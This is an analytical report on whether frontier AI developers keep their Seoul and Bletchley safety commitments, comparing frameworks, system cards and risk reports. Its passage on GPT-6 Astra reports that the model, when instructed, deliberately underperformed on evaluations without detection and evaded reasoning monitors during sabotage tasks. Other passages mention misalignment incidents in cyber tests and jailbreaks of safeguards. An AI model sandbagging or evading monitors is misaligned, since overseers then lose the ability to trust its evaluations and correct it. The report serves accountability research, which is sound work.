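# Do AI developers keep their international safety commitments? Company disclosures, how compliance is assessed, and why legislators doubt it

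## What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises, with no legal force, that sixteen AI developers made on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The companies agreed to assess whether their most capable models could cause severe harm, to decide in advance how much risk would be unacceptable, and to publish a document showing how they do this. Four more companies joined in February 2025.

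The Seoul commitments followed a year of similar promises. Seven American companies had made commitments to the White House in July 2023, the G7 countries had drawn up a code of conduct, and the British government had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. What companies undertook at Bletchley was much looser than what they undertook at Seoul, and the best-known Bletchley document contains no company promises. People easily confuse these texts. A ministry's written answer of January 2025, in the records of the UK Parliament (2025), groups the two summits together, referring to "the voluntary commitments secured at the Seoul and Bletchley AI Summits".

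### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the states affirm that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. No company signed, so a developer that publishes nothing has ignored the states' encouragement but has not broken a commitment under the declaration.

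In September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, asked leading AI developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists these areas, which include model testing, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the labelling of AI-generated content. The replies appeared on 27 October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), but the page that collects the policies also has one from Inflection.

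On the same day the government published its own suggestions for what such policies might contain, noting that they were a point of reference and not mandatory. Under one suggestion, "responsible capability scaling", a company would write down in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. The Seoul commitments later turned this idea into a promise. A group of 15 academics and researchers compared the companies' replies with the government's 42 suggested practices. No company met more than 82% of them, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*. The group was scoring written policies that companies had provided on request and at short notice, against a list published the same day, so the figure is weak evidence of how they behaved.

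The companies' other contribution concerned testing by governments, and its wording has caused confusion. On 2 November the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not attend this meeting. The chair's statement, the host's summary of what the participants thought, was published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place before and after deployment, and developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. No company promised in the statement to give a particular model to a particular body before release.

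Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the outcome more strongly. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he announced "a historic agreement" for governments and companies to test models before and after release, and added that companies should not "mark their own homework". Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported as fact that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, and cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to do so. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking its Bletchley promise on access is therefore relying on ministers' and journalists' accounts, or on unpublished assurances, because the chair's statement alone does not support the accusation.

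### The Seoul signatories and their deadline

At Seoul the companies put their names to a text. Ten of the first sixteen are North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral AI is French. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, Zhipu.ai is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* made much of this spread, with reason, since no earlier set of safety promises had a Chinese developer beside American ones. (The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a separate text the same day, the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. It is an agreement among states.)

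The only deadline in the commitments is in the preamble. The companies undertake to show how they have met the commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it assesses severe risks, what limits it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models.

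The British government added NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai to its list on 7 February, three days before the summit, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The change log on the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions the added organisations but no new deadline. Taken literally, the commitments gave these companies three days to publish a framework. Nobody seems to have held them to that, and it would be odd to call a framework from Magic or NVIDIA late in the way that one from Amazon could have been.

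### The eight undertakings

The commitments fall under three "outcomes": managing risk (I to V), accountability inside the company (VI), and openness to outsiders (VII and VIII). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording.

Under commitment I, signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessments should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people develop and use it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations, such as those by independent testers or the company's home government.

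Commitment II asks each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and to check whether a model has passed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. In an invented example, a developer might declare it intolerable for a model to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, then test each new model for that ability. The company should take advice from trusted actors when it sets a threshold, explain how it chose it, and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. Companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify whether the company or an outsider should be able to do this.

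Under Commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that keep risk under the threshold. The two examples in the text are changing how a model behaves and protecting unreleased weights.

Under Commitment IV, which made headlines, signatories set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. They continue developing or deploying it only if they assess that the residual risk, after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international AI safety report requested by the Bletchley countries, welcomed this in the government's release as a promise to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe. The commitment does require a halt, but only if the safeguards fail to bring the risk below the threshold and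 the company itself concludes that they have failed.

Under Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risk, set thresholds and check that mitigations work, and to contribute to emerging standards. Under Commitment VI, they promise to adhere to the first five commitments and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for doing so.

Under Commitment VII, a company should be publicly transparent about how it implements the first six commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. It should still share what it cannot publish with trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company is headquartered, so for OpenAI or Microsoft the natural recipient is the US government. The commitment does not name either of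 the governments that brokered it as a recipient.

Finally, under commitment VIII, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, whether the safety framework is adequate, and whether the company follows it.

### The wording that decides disputes

Each list of undertakings opens with "They will", and the main verbs in these lists (assess, set out, articulate, adhere) follow from those words. Most of the detail comes afterwards, in sentences with "should". For example, a signatory *will* set out thresholds and *should* explain how it chose them and give examples. A framework that contains thresholds but no examples falls short of what the drafters wanted, though the company can fairly argue that it kept its promise.

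"As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies assessment before and during training, the use of evaluations, government input on thresholds, and the private sharing of details that a company withholds from the public. These are the areas where outsiders would most like a firm duty. The text doesn't say who decides what is appropriate, so the company does, at least at first. A developer that trained a model for months without any risk assessment could answer that none was appropriate until the model was nearly finished. A critic could call that answer unreasonable, but no line in the text rules it out. The loose wording has some justification, because in 2024 nobody had settled methods for these tests, and the signatories ranged from the largest technology companies in the world to start-ups. A fixed testing schedule might have been wrong for half of them.

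Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", a company can keep it in full by writing "no outside body reviews our compliance with this framework". The company must disclose whether outsiders are involved, but it doesn't have to involve them. The disclosure is still somewhat useful, because critics can quote an admission, and saying nothing would breach the commitment.

The commercial exception in commitment VII lets a company withhold information only if publication would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company that withholds results from testing whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon should therefore be able to say what commercial harm publication would do, and why that harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing. It could also invoke the other exception, by arguing that the details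 would themselves help someone build a weapon. But the company weighs the harm against the benefit privately and need not publish its reasons.

The permission to change is the hardest part to interpret. Because the science is still developing, the preamble allows the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, provided that they are open about changes and explain them in public updates. Suppose a company raises a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, and publishes its reasons. On a strict reading, it has changed its approach to a fixed goal, and must still show that the new threshold marks an intolerable risk. On a looser reading, the words in brackets may mean that the content of those paragraphs can change too, including the promise to halt. The text allows either reading, but the strict one fits the structure better because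 the preamble refers to approaches to *meeting* the three outcomes, and an approach that abandons an outcome does not meet it.

The definition of frontier AI also matters because it limits every reference to a model in the eight paragraphs. It excludes models that trail the best ones, and no one is assigned to rule on borderline cases. A company whose models all trail could have committed to little more than a framework. The text also doesn't define "deploy". *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the time of the summit, regrets that the text doesn't mention internal deployment, where a developer uses an unreleased model in its own work, such as building the next one. Commitment I does cover the whole life of a model, but it is unclear whether giving a model to one's own engineers counts as the deployment that must wait for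 an assessment.

### Older promises inside the preamble

One sentence of the preamble has little to do with thresholds or frameworks. In it the signatories affirm that they will implement "current best practices", and eight items follow. These are the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order and nearly the same words:

- internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
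- information sharing;
- cybersecurity for model weights;
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws;
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- public reports on what models can and cannot do;
- research on societal risks;
- the use of AI on the world's greatest problems.

The item on cybersecurity is the same word for word. Elsewhere "incent" became "incentivize" and "society's greatest challenges" became the world's.

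The Seoul preamble omits the explanation under each heading of the 2023 White House commitments. This omission matters most for public reports. Companies promised the White House a report for "all new significant model public releases" within scope, including the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. The Seoul preamble keeps only the heading, which covers reporting on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and mentions neither individual releases nor safety tests. So if a company releases a major model with no safety report, the 2023 text supports a stronger charge against it. A critic who relies on the Seoul text has to argue from commitment VII and its exceptions.

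The White House text's commitments on particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, every leading model since then is covered, but if it means the day of release, a model slightly weaker than a rival's would not be.

It also had fewer signatories. The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by EPIC, an American privacy group. Eight more followed that September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia (McKay, *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts*). Nine of the first sixteen Seoul signatories had therefore already made these promises in fuller form. The other seven, including xAI and Mistral,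 were making them for the first time, and only as bare headings.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions, similar in content to the White House commitments, that any organisation developing advanced AI may endorse. The G7 left monitoring for later. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on the eleven actions through a standard questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

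### Two senses of compliance

A company can comply with the Seoul commitments formally or substantively. Formal compliance means doing the visible act it promised, such as publishing a framework before the Paris summit. Substantive compliance means achieving the promise's purpose, such as keeping a model's risk below the stated threshold. A company can do one without the other. It might publish an excellent framework on time and then ignore it, or test carefully and hold back a dangerous model without publishing anything.

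Much of the argument over these commitments confuses formal compliance with substantive compliance. A company points to its published framework, which is evidence of formal compliance, and a critic replies that nobody knows whether the safeguards work, which is a doubt about substance. The company and the critic can both be right. The table sorts the eight commitments by the kind of evidence that would show whether they have been kept.

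| Commitment | A public document | A dated public act | Information only the company holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks | – | A safety report that appears no later than the model | When staff ran the tests, and everything they found |
| II. Set thresholds | Thresholds, reasons and examples in the framework | – | How close each model is to a threshold |
| III. Explain mitigations | The framework's account of safeguards | – | Whether the safeguards work as described |
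| IV. Act at the threshold | The processes in the framework | A release, delay or halt after the company reports a crossed threshold | The judgment that residual risk is low enough |
| V. Keep investing | – | – | Spending, staff and progress on better tests |
| VI. Adhere and assign roles | Named roles and committees | – | Whether those people have the resources and authority they need |
| VII. Be transparent | – | Reports on implementation; updates when the approach changes | What the company withheld, and why |
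| VIII. Explain outsiders' part | A statement of who takes part, even if it is "nobody" | – | Whether the statement is true |

Commitments II, III, IV and VIII are easy to check on paper, and a reader with the company's framework can do most of it in an afternoon. For I and VII, it helps to compare the dates of the report and the model's release, because a report published weeks later is weaker evidence of what the company knew at release. Outsiders can see very little of V. The forum commentary on the Seoul text marked V and VI "too meta to evaluate", which is fair for V but slightly harsh for VI, since a company can at least name the people responsible. Its more serious criticism is that this kind of check does not cover where a company has set its thresholds or whether its mitigations are sufficient. The commentary describes both as crucial, but also as hard to evaluate or to write commitments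 about.

The items in the right-hand column would matter less if somebody had the power to request them. The Seoul text provides for no monitor, reporting form or penalty. Each company structures and words its framework differently, so anyone who wants to compare two of them must first build a comparison grid. No official is responsible for contacting a company that never publishes a framework, and nobody reviews a company's claim to the commercial exception.

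Supporters expected public scrutiny to put pressure on companies. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the May 2024 release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This depends on people paying attention, but according to the forum commentary from the same month, they paid almost none to what existing safety policies contained or to whether companies were following them.

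Others treated the commitments as a step towards law. Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. In its written answer of January 2025, the British government likewise restated its intention to place binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July a member of Parliament asked what it was doing to make sure that signatories honoured the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, was in regular discussion with all the major developers about their frameworks. She did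 not say what the government would do if a company broke its commitments.

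## What developers disclose about their own safety work

Most of what the public knows about how signatories keep the Seoul commitments comes from four kinds of document that the signatories publish themselves. A safety framework sets out a company's rules. A system card or model card reports on the safety tests of one model. A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models. A company's answers to the OECD's questionnaire describe how it carries out the G7 code.

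### What each document contains

Safety frameworks address commitments II, III and IV, which cover thresholds, mitigations, and what happens when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels for each danger. A model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model is "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

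Other frameworks are less complete. METR compared the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and found that all of them described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework had none of these three elements, so it does little to meet commitments II and IV, even though Cohere counts as having published a framework. Companies can revise their frameworks at any time without outside approval.

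Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's comparison. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index compiled before NVIDIA published its framework, listed six of them as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

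System cards, which developers normally publish when they release a model, are the main evidence on commitment I, the promise to assess risks. They also help fulfil commitment VII, on transparency. One of the fullest is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also hired or invited external evaluators. It says their input contributes to its risk findings and launch decisions.

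One result in that card shows how much depends on the company's interpretation. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety refusals could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that strong models score alike) and measured the effect on simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but a reader who disagrees can only object, because Anthropic built the test, set the threshold and interpreted the score.

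Risk reports are newer. They grew out of a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic examined the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The company chose the name "risk report" to show that it wasn't yet claiming to have reached any predetermined level of risk. Since February 2026, its policy has required a report every three to six months. Each report explains how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause a catastrophe and the company's safeguards relate to one another, which a card about a single release does less well. Risk reports are therefore relevant to all of commitments I to IV.

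The second report came out in August 2026 and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, identifies the changes in the 186-page report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier risk estimate for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously missed gap of eleven months in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to reveal. His approval assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst findings without saying so.

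The OECD questionnaire has seven parts, including ones on risk evaluation, security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. The first answers appeared in April 2025. Each company describes its practices in its own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The answers are strictly evidence about the G7 code, but they overlap with commitments V to VIII, on which cards give little detail. All companies answer the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare than their frameworks. However, the questions concern the organisation as a whole, so an answer such as "we test all major models before release" does not show whether the company tested a particular model in time.

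### Claude Opus 5.5, commitment by commitment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, the day the model was released, sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of its own development work attributable to AI, and it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

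The table compares these findings and the related documents with the eight commitments. The last column lists what Anthropic leaves out when it summarises its risk findings in the card.

| Commitment | What a reader can confirm | What a reader must trust | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks | The card came out with the model; METR says it tested the model before release | The results of Anthropic's own tests | Test dates and findings from during training |
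| II. Set thresholds | CB-1 and CB-2 have public definitions | That the model falls short of CB-2 | How far short it falls |
| III. Explain mitigations | Anthropic names the earlier models whose biological and cyber safeguards it reused | That the safeguards work in practice | How often attempts to get round them succeed |
| IV. Act at the threshold | Anthropic applied expanded biological safeguards to a model it places at CB-1 | That the remaining risk is acceptable | What result would have stopped the release |
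| V. Keep investing | Anthropic describes new kinds of alignment test | That it spends enough on them | Spending and staff |
| VI. Adhere and assign roles | Anthropic's policy has a chapter on governance | That the people responsible have enough authority | Who approved this release |
| VII. Be transparent | The card and a version of the risk report are public | That the redactions in the risk report are justified | The redacted evidence |
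| VIII. Explain outsiders' part | Anthropic names two external evaluators | How much their findings affected the launch | An outside check that Anthropic followed its policy |

Anthropic based its CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It writes that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. In the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, Anthropic held its judgment on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". That uncertainty also applies to Opus 5.5, although the newer summary doesn't repeat it.

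The finding on AI research has outside support, but less than the card might suggest. Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) reports that its testing involved five tasks, with access to the model over ten business days, under an unpaid agreement. METR wanted to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Its work is therefore good evidence on commitment I, which mentions external evaluations, but not evidence that Anthropic applied its own rules correctly.

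By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also stopped registering improvements between models. thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the previous model's card, that Anthropic was judging autonomy by "vibes" because its tests were saturated. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic also tracks the speed of its own development. But measuring that speed and deciding how much of it to credit to AI both require judgments that outsiders can't repeat.

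The summary rates misalignment risk but gives no threshold. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of the company's most capable public model "very low". By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change, but readers can't tell how much higher the rating would have to go before the company held back a model, which commitments II and IV are meant to settle in advance.

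Even an accurate description of a safeguard doesn't show whether it is running. Anthropic says it has applied the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards). Before August, a reader of its documents would also have believed that its biological classifiers were running as described. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they were not running on 133 million conversations. Anthropic's own staff missed the gap for months, so an outsider with only the documents could not have found it.

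The card contains results that a company would rather not publicise. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best scores of any model on the company's automated alignment test. The card, however, reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic tested as agents, without the extra safeguards used in its products. Anthropic also concedes that current tests cannot find every failure before release, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) noted. These admissions make the rest of the card more credible, but they do not change the right-hand columns of the table.

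The Seoul commitments are only one reason for a card this detailed. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers its duties under a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. By 2026 a company may be publishing its tests because a regulator expects them, so the existence of a card is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes a voluntary promise from 2024.

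### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a short list of seven safety points and a full system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is clearer than Anthropic's summary about crossed thresholds because it opens by stating that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This directly addresses the part of commitment II that requires a company to check whether a model has passed a threshold.

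OpenAI also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. When testers instructed Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Seoul text did not specifically require OpenAI to publish these findings.

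The overview is weaker on commitment IV. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model at the Critical level. OpenAI lists stricter isolation, monitoring and training against misuse in the overview, but doesn't state there how much risk remains. Several of its claims only compare Astra with Sol. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. A model can improve that much on its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release. Anthropic's rating of "low" is only its own opinion, but it does address how much risk remains.

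The full Astra card has a dated list of changes, which makes it easier to hold OpenAI to what it published on a given day. OpenAI corrected some health results on 22 September after finding a misconfigured test, and noted the same day that it had updated some alignment evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). It also added appendices on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Critics who quote the card should say which version they used.

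OpenAI's cards have often been shorter than Anthropic's. thezvi's review *GPT 5.5* called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" and said it told readers relatively little about what was going on. This is one reader's opinion, and important details can also be hard to find in a long card. A short card that states the threshold, the result and the reason for release would serve the Seoul commitments better than a 200-page card that omits them.

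The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as METR quotes them, differ most in how firmly they commit the company. Google DeepMind's third version defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. It covers the widest range of risks of the three: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but it promises outright that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".

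xAI's framework contains numerical thresholds, which most others lack and which ought to make breaches easier to identify. But xAI describes them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is permission to itself and falls short of a promise. METR also found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, no stated schedule for evaluations and no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. The last omission matters because a half-hearted test can leave a model under any numerical limit.

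### The pledge to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The company promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build them before it could meet its own safety standards. Later versions specified the safeguards required at each capability threshold and kept conditions for halting both development and deployment.

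Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported the central change, that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and puts its commitments relating to competitors in an appendix. This version also includes the risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a public list of safety goals that the company sets for itself.

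Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stops to put safeguards in place while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also argued that no single company could achieve some of the protections in its higher tiers, such as security against the most capable states. It preferred to admit this before it faced the choice rather than reinterpret its rules afterwards.

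Critics mostly accept that the competitive pressure is real, but object that Anthropic knew about it when it made the promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. That flexibility makes compliance harder to judge, because the old policy at least described an event that outsiders could look for, a pause, and a roadmap is easier to satisfy. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

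Some later changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, also from April, authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic set up the Trust to help choose its board. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so anyone assessing a release has to check which version applied on the day.

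In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The same revision dropped the framework's lower risk levels, leaving only High and Critical, and removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, from September 2025.

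Meta can apply its safety commitment more leniently without rewriting it, because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help with a biological weapon, then on a plain reading Meta's model does not uniquely enable the attack, and Meta's firm promise to stop development does not apply.

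### Whether a rewritten framework breaks the Seoul text

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy along with an announcement and a list of revisions, so it met the Seoul preamble's condition that companies explain their changes publicly. Commitment IV determines whether the change itself is permissible. Under it, companies promise to halt above a threshold, with no exception for those with competitors close behind.

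If only the methods may change, as the strict reading holds, version 3.0 conflicts with the Seoul text even if Anthropic never uses the new freedom. Commitment IV requires a company to set out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and Anthropic's current policy would let it carry on in some circumstances. On the looser reading, Anthropic could change even this if it explained why. The strict reading seems better, because a promise to halt that lapses when a competitor catches up offers no protection when companies are most tempted to break it.

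Defenders have a reply that doesn't depend on the looser reading. Commitment II lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, and a company could argue that only the risk its own model adds should count. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, withholding this one prevents very little harm. That can be true for a single company, but if every signatory reasons this way, none ever halts, and each can truthfully say that its model made little difference. Twenty companies made the same promise partly to avoid that outcome, so measuring only added risk defeats much of the promise's purpose.

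So far this is a dispute about the policy's wording. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2 and that the risk is low. It has not said that it released the model above a threshold because of competition. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic weakened its response to commitment IV in February 2026, but this card does not show that it deployed a model whose risk it had judged intolerable.

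The change to the biological threshold bears more directly on Anthropic's conduct. A model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, but now it must "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web points out that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

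Anthropic's reason is that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing new weapons, so a model that cannot replace such experts does not remove the main obstacle. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi responded that this assumes a single bottleneck, when a model could also be dangerous by helping with other parts of the work. He also noted that the policy calls the change a revision, while the Claude Opus 4.8 system card calls it a clarification. The difference matters under the preamble because a reader who sees only "clarification" would not realise that the threshold had become harder to reach.

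Anthropic has published the new threshold and a reason for it, which is what the preamble calls for. To comply in substance, it would also have to show that the help its models can already give is tolerable under its present safeguards. Showing this would take detailed evidence about weapons, much of which a responsible company would not publish.

### What companies withhold

Some secrecy is necessary. A complete account of how a model failed to design a pathogen could show a reader which steps to get help with elsewhere. Details of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and attackers could use a published list of successful jailbreaks until the company fixed them. Trade secrets are a harder case because training methods and computing budgets have commercial value but can also help show how quickly a company is approaching a threshold.

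Commitment VII allows both kinds of secrecy, and the company decides what qualifies. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of the first risk report under its new policy. The August report explains the scope of redactions, but readers cannot check how Anthropic applied the rules. The Next Web reports that the August version also conceals an incident. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, read and judge the concealed passage, which is no substitute for review by an independent reader.

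A better arrangement, in which an outside reviewer sees what a company withholds from the public, already exists on a small scale. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, METR read a version with five passages that the public version omits. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on evidence that is not public. Readers still can't see the omitted passages, but they learn that someone outside the company has. This is in line with commitment VII, under which companies should share with trusted actors what they cannot publish.

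That review dealt with one section of one report, and Anthropic had to agree to it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of an entire risk report since April 2026, but it had not requested one when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

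## Grading the published safety frameworks

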